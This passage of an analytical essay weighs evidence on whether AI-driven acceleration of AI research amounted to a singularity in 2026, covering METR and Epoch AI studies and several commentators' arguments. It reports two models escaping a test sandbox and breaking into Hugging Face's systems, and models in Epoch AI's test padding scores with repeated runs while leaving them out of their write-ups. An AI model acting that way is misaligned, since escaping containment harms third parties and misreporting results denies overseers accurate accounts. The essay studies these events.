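The most valuable unknown is how quickly AI research becomes cheaper to run at a fixed quality. Tadepalli calculates that learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the best one comes from a small set of publicly available models. AI companies could measure the rate much better on their own systems.

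To separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power, a forecaster would need to know how each company divides its research budget among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report this. Companies could also check how well small experiments have predicted the results of large ones. If the predictions stayed accurate across very different sizes, a fixed supply of chips would be a much weaker obstacle.

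Chan and colleagues also point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks are likely to stay difficult for AI, or how much those tasks would slow everything else. The generation time is easier to track, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report it separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A steady fall in generation time from one round to the next would support a forecast that progress will keep speeding up for a while.

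A forecaster could use these numbers to estimate how fast the first few rounds would go after AI took over the research. Later rounds would depend on the shortest possible generation time, how quickly returns fall, and how high the ceiling is. Nobody can measure those directly until AI gets much closer to them, and by then the explosion might be nearly over.

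## The 2026 dispute over whether the singularity has begun

In 2026, people began to argue about whether an intelligence explosion had already started. On July 25, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a security evaluation, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In the autumn, METR and Epoch AI published evidence on how much AI was contributing to AI research. The evidence shows a real acceleration, but it would look much the same in a pseudo-singularity, in which AI drives rapid change without sustaining its own acceleration across all fields.

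### What each side meant by the word

Altman did not define "singularity", but his earlier remarks suggest that he meant the beginning of a process. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes him in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) as saying in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, can get back out. On this reading, the singularity can be under way years before any machine is superhuman. His claim about takeoff is still premature in the usual sense of "takeoff", because AI has not yet reached human level across most kinds of work.

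Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, replied that the term "has a precise meaning", which they took from Vinge's 1993 essay. They defined the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and starts improving itself, and progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Their definition combines the intelligence explosion with the prediction horizon. It is narrower than Vinge's, because he also allowed for superhuman intelligence in biologically enhanced people.

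Riemer and Peter gave two reasons for thinking that the singularity has not begun. First, a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed afterward, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better one takes another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Second, they argued that human and machine intelligence do not lie on a single scale, so it makes no sense to ask when one will pass the other.

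The point about fixed weights doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since each generation of AI could help build the next. The point about ladders is harder to dismiss. AI could surpass people at AI research even if no single ladder exists, but if abilities are largely separate, better research might not produce AI that is better at everything.

Marcus tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them:

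- If the singularity means technology beyond human control, people can still switch AI off, and a person at OpenAI launched the exercise that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
- If it means people merging with AI, as Kurzweil expects, brain implants are nowhere near good enough.
- If it means that nobody can see into the future any longer, we have not reached that point either.
- If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, AI falls far short. Marcus lists ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and thinks current AI can do at most two.

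Marcus is right that AI has not reached any of these points. But they would mark a singularity that is well advanced or complete, whereas Altman seems to have meant one that had just begun. To test Altman's claim, we need to know whether AI is speeding up AI development and whether that speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published the most detailed evidence of a speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. For eleven weeks, METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time researchers inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

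METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of overall ability. The estimate depends a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
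| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, but did not mention that this applied only to well-specified tasks.

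*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of it. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone accounts for a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. That matches the figure that led Lifland and his colleagues to shorten their forecasts.

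Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about what it showed overall. So even people with access to a leading company's internal data could not say with confidence how strong the feedback was.

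Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models could be read as a single jump when the Mythos model arrived, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that reading. Forecasters had also expected less acceleration. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

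### How much extra research a doubling requires

If AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 3 times as fast to double the total. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.
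2. Software progress needs both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the labor speed-up may now have to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Cotra says a tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. This is stronger than giving each researcher ten assistants, who would get in one another's way.

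Cotra argues that the effect could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But by the same arithmetic, the rate of progress rises much more slowly than labor. If software and compute used to contribute equally, doubling progress again, to 4 times the old rate, would require software to improve 7 times as fast as it originally did. That would take 49 times the original labor, more than five times the amount needed for the first doubling, even before ideas get harder to find. AI might supply this labor, since better models do more research and companies keep buying chips, but METR's measurement covers only the first doubling.

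Anthropic's safety policy includes a similar test. The company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that Anthropic's models from July may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

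### Whether insiders can feel the difference

People who work with AI every day are poor judges of how much it speeds them up. In an early 2025 experiment by METR (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, but nobody has shown that people have become better at judging its effect.

The experiment has also become harder to repeat. METR (2026) ran a follow-up in which developers' choice of tasks distorted the results. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks they most want AI's help with, the study will underestimate the benefit.

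Counting output, by contrast, can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had a few years earlier, but says this almost certainly exaggerates how much more productive they became. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as useful as before, eight times as much code means researchers get more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

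A pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids some of these problems. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This supports the idea that newer models help researchers more, but the study compares two models on a single task with a clear score and doesn't measure how much faster a company invents better AI.

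### Epoch AI's test of invention

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a piece of AI research from start to finish. Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stage of training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

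On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline. But it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the extra time and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If the scores of identical runs typically vary by one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above their average, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned them in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all.

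Newer models did better but still did not match the human result, even though they had probably seen the human paper in training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out.

One invention and a handful of models are too few to show how far AI is from automating research in general. The result is also compatible with METR's, because researchers who choose the problems and catch the mistakes can work much faster with an AI that would fail on its own. But the result counts against the claim that the process already sustains itself, since a human has to check everything the AI reports.

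### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that such failures won't last. A few months earlier, Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument runs roughly as follows:

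1. AI progressed very quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In 2023 it could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 it solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours.
2. It did this without showing that it could ask deep new questions or open new fields.
3. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the goal is understanding. AI companies mostly want methods that work, so solving well-defined problems is worth more to them.
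4. AI research also has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.
5. Better learning methods are useful in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for images too.
6. So AI that is good at AI research will soon produce AI that is good at nearly everything.

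Patel suggests that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already had important pieces of it. An AI that keeps combining known ideas might find many such inventions. AI has already made progress this way on some well-defined research tasks. According to Tom's Hardware, when Anthropic asked its models to make training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled its speed in May 2025, and a preview of Mythos made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

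Step 4 is the weak point because AI gets slower and less reliable feedback from AI research than from mathematics. A proof checker gives a definite answer, and an invalid proof cannot pass by luck. Scores in AI research vary by chance, as Epoch AI's test showed, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Klainerman objects to the argument on broader grounds. He thinks proofs don't show that AI can invent new concepts, and asks what measure an AI could have optimized to discover calculus. He also compares self-improving AI to the attempt to create life in a laboratory. Chemists can make many of a cell's components, but they can't get those components to sustain one another. AI likewise improves parts of its own training, but no system yet keeps the whole process going. Patel answers the point about concepts by noting that deep learning advanced for fifteen years without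 much new theory, but the point about sustaining the process is still open.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the writer Ramez Naam agrees that AI is helping to improve itself, but argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. For example, if each improvement triggers 0.2 further improvements on average, the total effect is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 times the original. If each triggers 0.1, the total is 1.11 times the original. AI would add to progress, but each chain of improvements would soon die out.

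Naam's reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources that companies need to keep up the current pace. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. In that case, AI could do more and more of the research without progress speeding up, because each idea would also take more work to find.

Naam also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, which appeared less than six weeks later, weakens this part of the argument because AI at Anthropic seems to have more than offset the growing difficulty. It does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because a faster rate shows that AI is helping but not how much further improvement each improvement brings, which determines the loop's strength. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) had similarly argued in March that self-improvement is real but does not lead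 to a fast takeoff.

Naam still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, so his forecast is close to a pseudo-singularity. Noah Smith, the blogger who published the essay, wrote in its preface that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not an explosion comes first. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about explosions. But the distinction matters for forecasting, because a trend measured in 2026 would be a much better guide to a pseudo-singularity than to an explosion.

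### Gains that stay with the tests

Tom Reed explains how AI could take over AI research and still not become generally superintelligent. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes the name from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. His argument has five steps:

1. AI becomes good at tasks it can practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have nothing to practice on. The internet contains plenty of advice about managing a company, but no record of each step a manager takes. Code is an exception, because the text is the work itself.
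3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulations are a poor substitute. An AI inside a data center can't tell whether a higher score in a simulation would mean success in the world, and some information doesn't exist until customers, voters or opponents have responded.
5. So AI that improves itself in isolation will appear to approach superintelligence on tests, while most other abilities arrive only as fast as companies put AI to work in the economy.

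Programming provides some evidence for this. Software maintainers would have rejected almost half of one set of AI-written bug fixes that an automatic grader had accepted. Similarly, the repeated runs in Epoch AI's test raised the models' scores without improving the method. And Hong found that even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index fell short of the standard for an employee.

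Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, admits that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, but thinks researchers can measure general learning ability directly. They could test, for example, how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Recent results give this some support. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that three new models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. This finding also weakens the contrast Riemer and Peter draw between AI and human learning.

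An AI that learns quickly on the job would need far less practice beforehand. Reed anticipated this reply and answered that isolated researchers could not tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. A board game has clear rules and a score, so success at one doesn't refute his view. Quick learning in an unfamiliar office would be much stronger evidence against it.

### An earlier false alarm

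The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, offered another explanation of an apparent singularity, after ChatGPT had set off a wave of excitement. He agreed that something fundamental had changed over the previous decade, but thought it had happened to research in general, and that machine learning had simply gone furthest. Researchers had combined three practices:

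- They shared their data openly.
- They shared code that others could rerun exactly.
- They competed in public challenges with an agreed score.

With online services, a researcher could rerun someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change something and share the result. Good ideas spread very quickly, and outsiders who saw the steady advances inferred that a mysterious power had emerged inside AI. Donoho thought other methods could have produced similar progress if they had received as much investment as neural networks.

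If he was right, research can speed up dramatically without any AI improving AI. But the pace rises only once and then holds steady. Cutting the wait for data and code from a month to a day saves researchers 29 days per round, and removing the rest of the wait would save only one more.

Donoho's account fits the years up to 2023 better than 2026. Leading companies now share much less, as Anthropic's redactions show, and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI. Even so, AI agents may be having a similar effect inside each company by making experiments easier to set up and repeat. If so, some of the speed-up METR measured could be another one-time gain.

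### Economic tests

If AI's gains were spreading widely, they should eventually appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus, whose work Thorstad cites, devised tests for this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" to mean a point after which rapid improvement in information technology makes economic growth accelerate sharply.

In Nordhaus's account, whether economic growth speeds up depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Suppose computing output grows by 30% a year and everything else by 2%. If computing is 5% of the economy, total growth is 3.4%, but if it is half the economy, total growth is 16%. If computing gets cheaper and people use much more of it, its share rises and growth speeds up. If they can't easily use it in place of other things, its share stays small and the slower sectors limit total growth.

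Nordhaus therefore looked for faster productivity growth and for a growing share of national income going to capital as machines replace workers. He also checked whether information technology was making up more of that capital, and whether consumers were spending more of their budgets on the products it makes cheaper. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away.

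His data predate the spread of large language models, and newer signs are mixed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But Marcus cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers were planning to add staff again, partly because of AI's costs and limitations, which is not what we would expect to see if AI were replacing workers on a wide scale.

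The economic tests will probably detect an intelligence explosion late. If AI revenue started at 0.1% of the economy and grew eightfold in a year, it would add at most 0.7 percentage points to that year's growth, and the total could look like growth in an ordinary good year. Another eightfold rise would add up to 5.6 points. Weak growth in 2026 is therefore little evidence against an explosion having begun that year.

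### Signs that would separate the two

A doubled rate of progress could be a single step up or the first of many. The next stretch of progress that would have taken two years at the old rate will take one year if the new rate holds, or six months if it doubles again. Repeating METR's assessment in late 2027 would help distinguish these cases, but with a 95% range as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, only a rise to about 3 or more would clearly stand out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains why even that would not settle what happens in later rounds.

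The human share of research is changing faster. Patel cites Anthropic's figures that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A straight line through those points reaches 50% in early 2027 and 100% in early 2028. But by Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work could make research at most 1.35 times as fast. The largest speedups would come from automating the last few percent, which may be the hardest to automate.

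The table sets out what each reading would lead us to expect.

| Observation | Would favor a pseudo-singularity | Would favor the start of a true singularity | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of gains | AI improves quickly in code and mathematics but slowly where results are hard to check | AI improves as quickly at work it has not practiced | Uneven, though some new models learn from practice |
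| Human share of research | People still choose the problems and check the results | The human share approaches zero and progress keeps speeding up | Falling quickly at Anthropic, by the company's own measure |
| Generation time | Each round of improvement settles at a minimum of weeks or months | Rounds keep getting shorter | No regular public figures |
| Progress at fixed compute | Progress slows when companies stop adding chips | Progress keeps speeding up on the same chips | Untested, although METR found that compute growth did not explain the speed-up |
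| Economic growth | AI companies grow quickly and the wider economy changes little | Growth passes 10% a year without a preceding recession and keeps rising | Rapid growth in AI revenue, with no comparable change in the whole economy |
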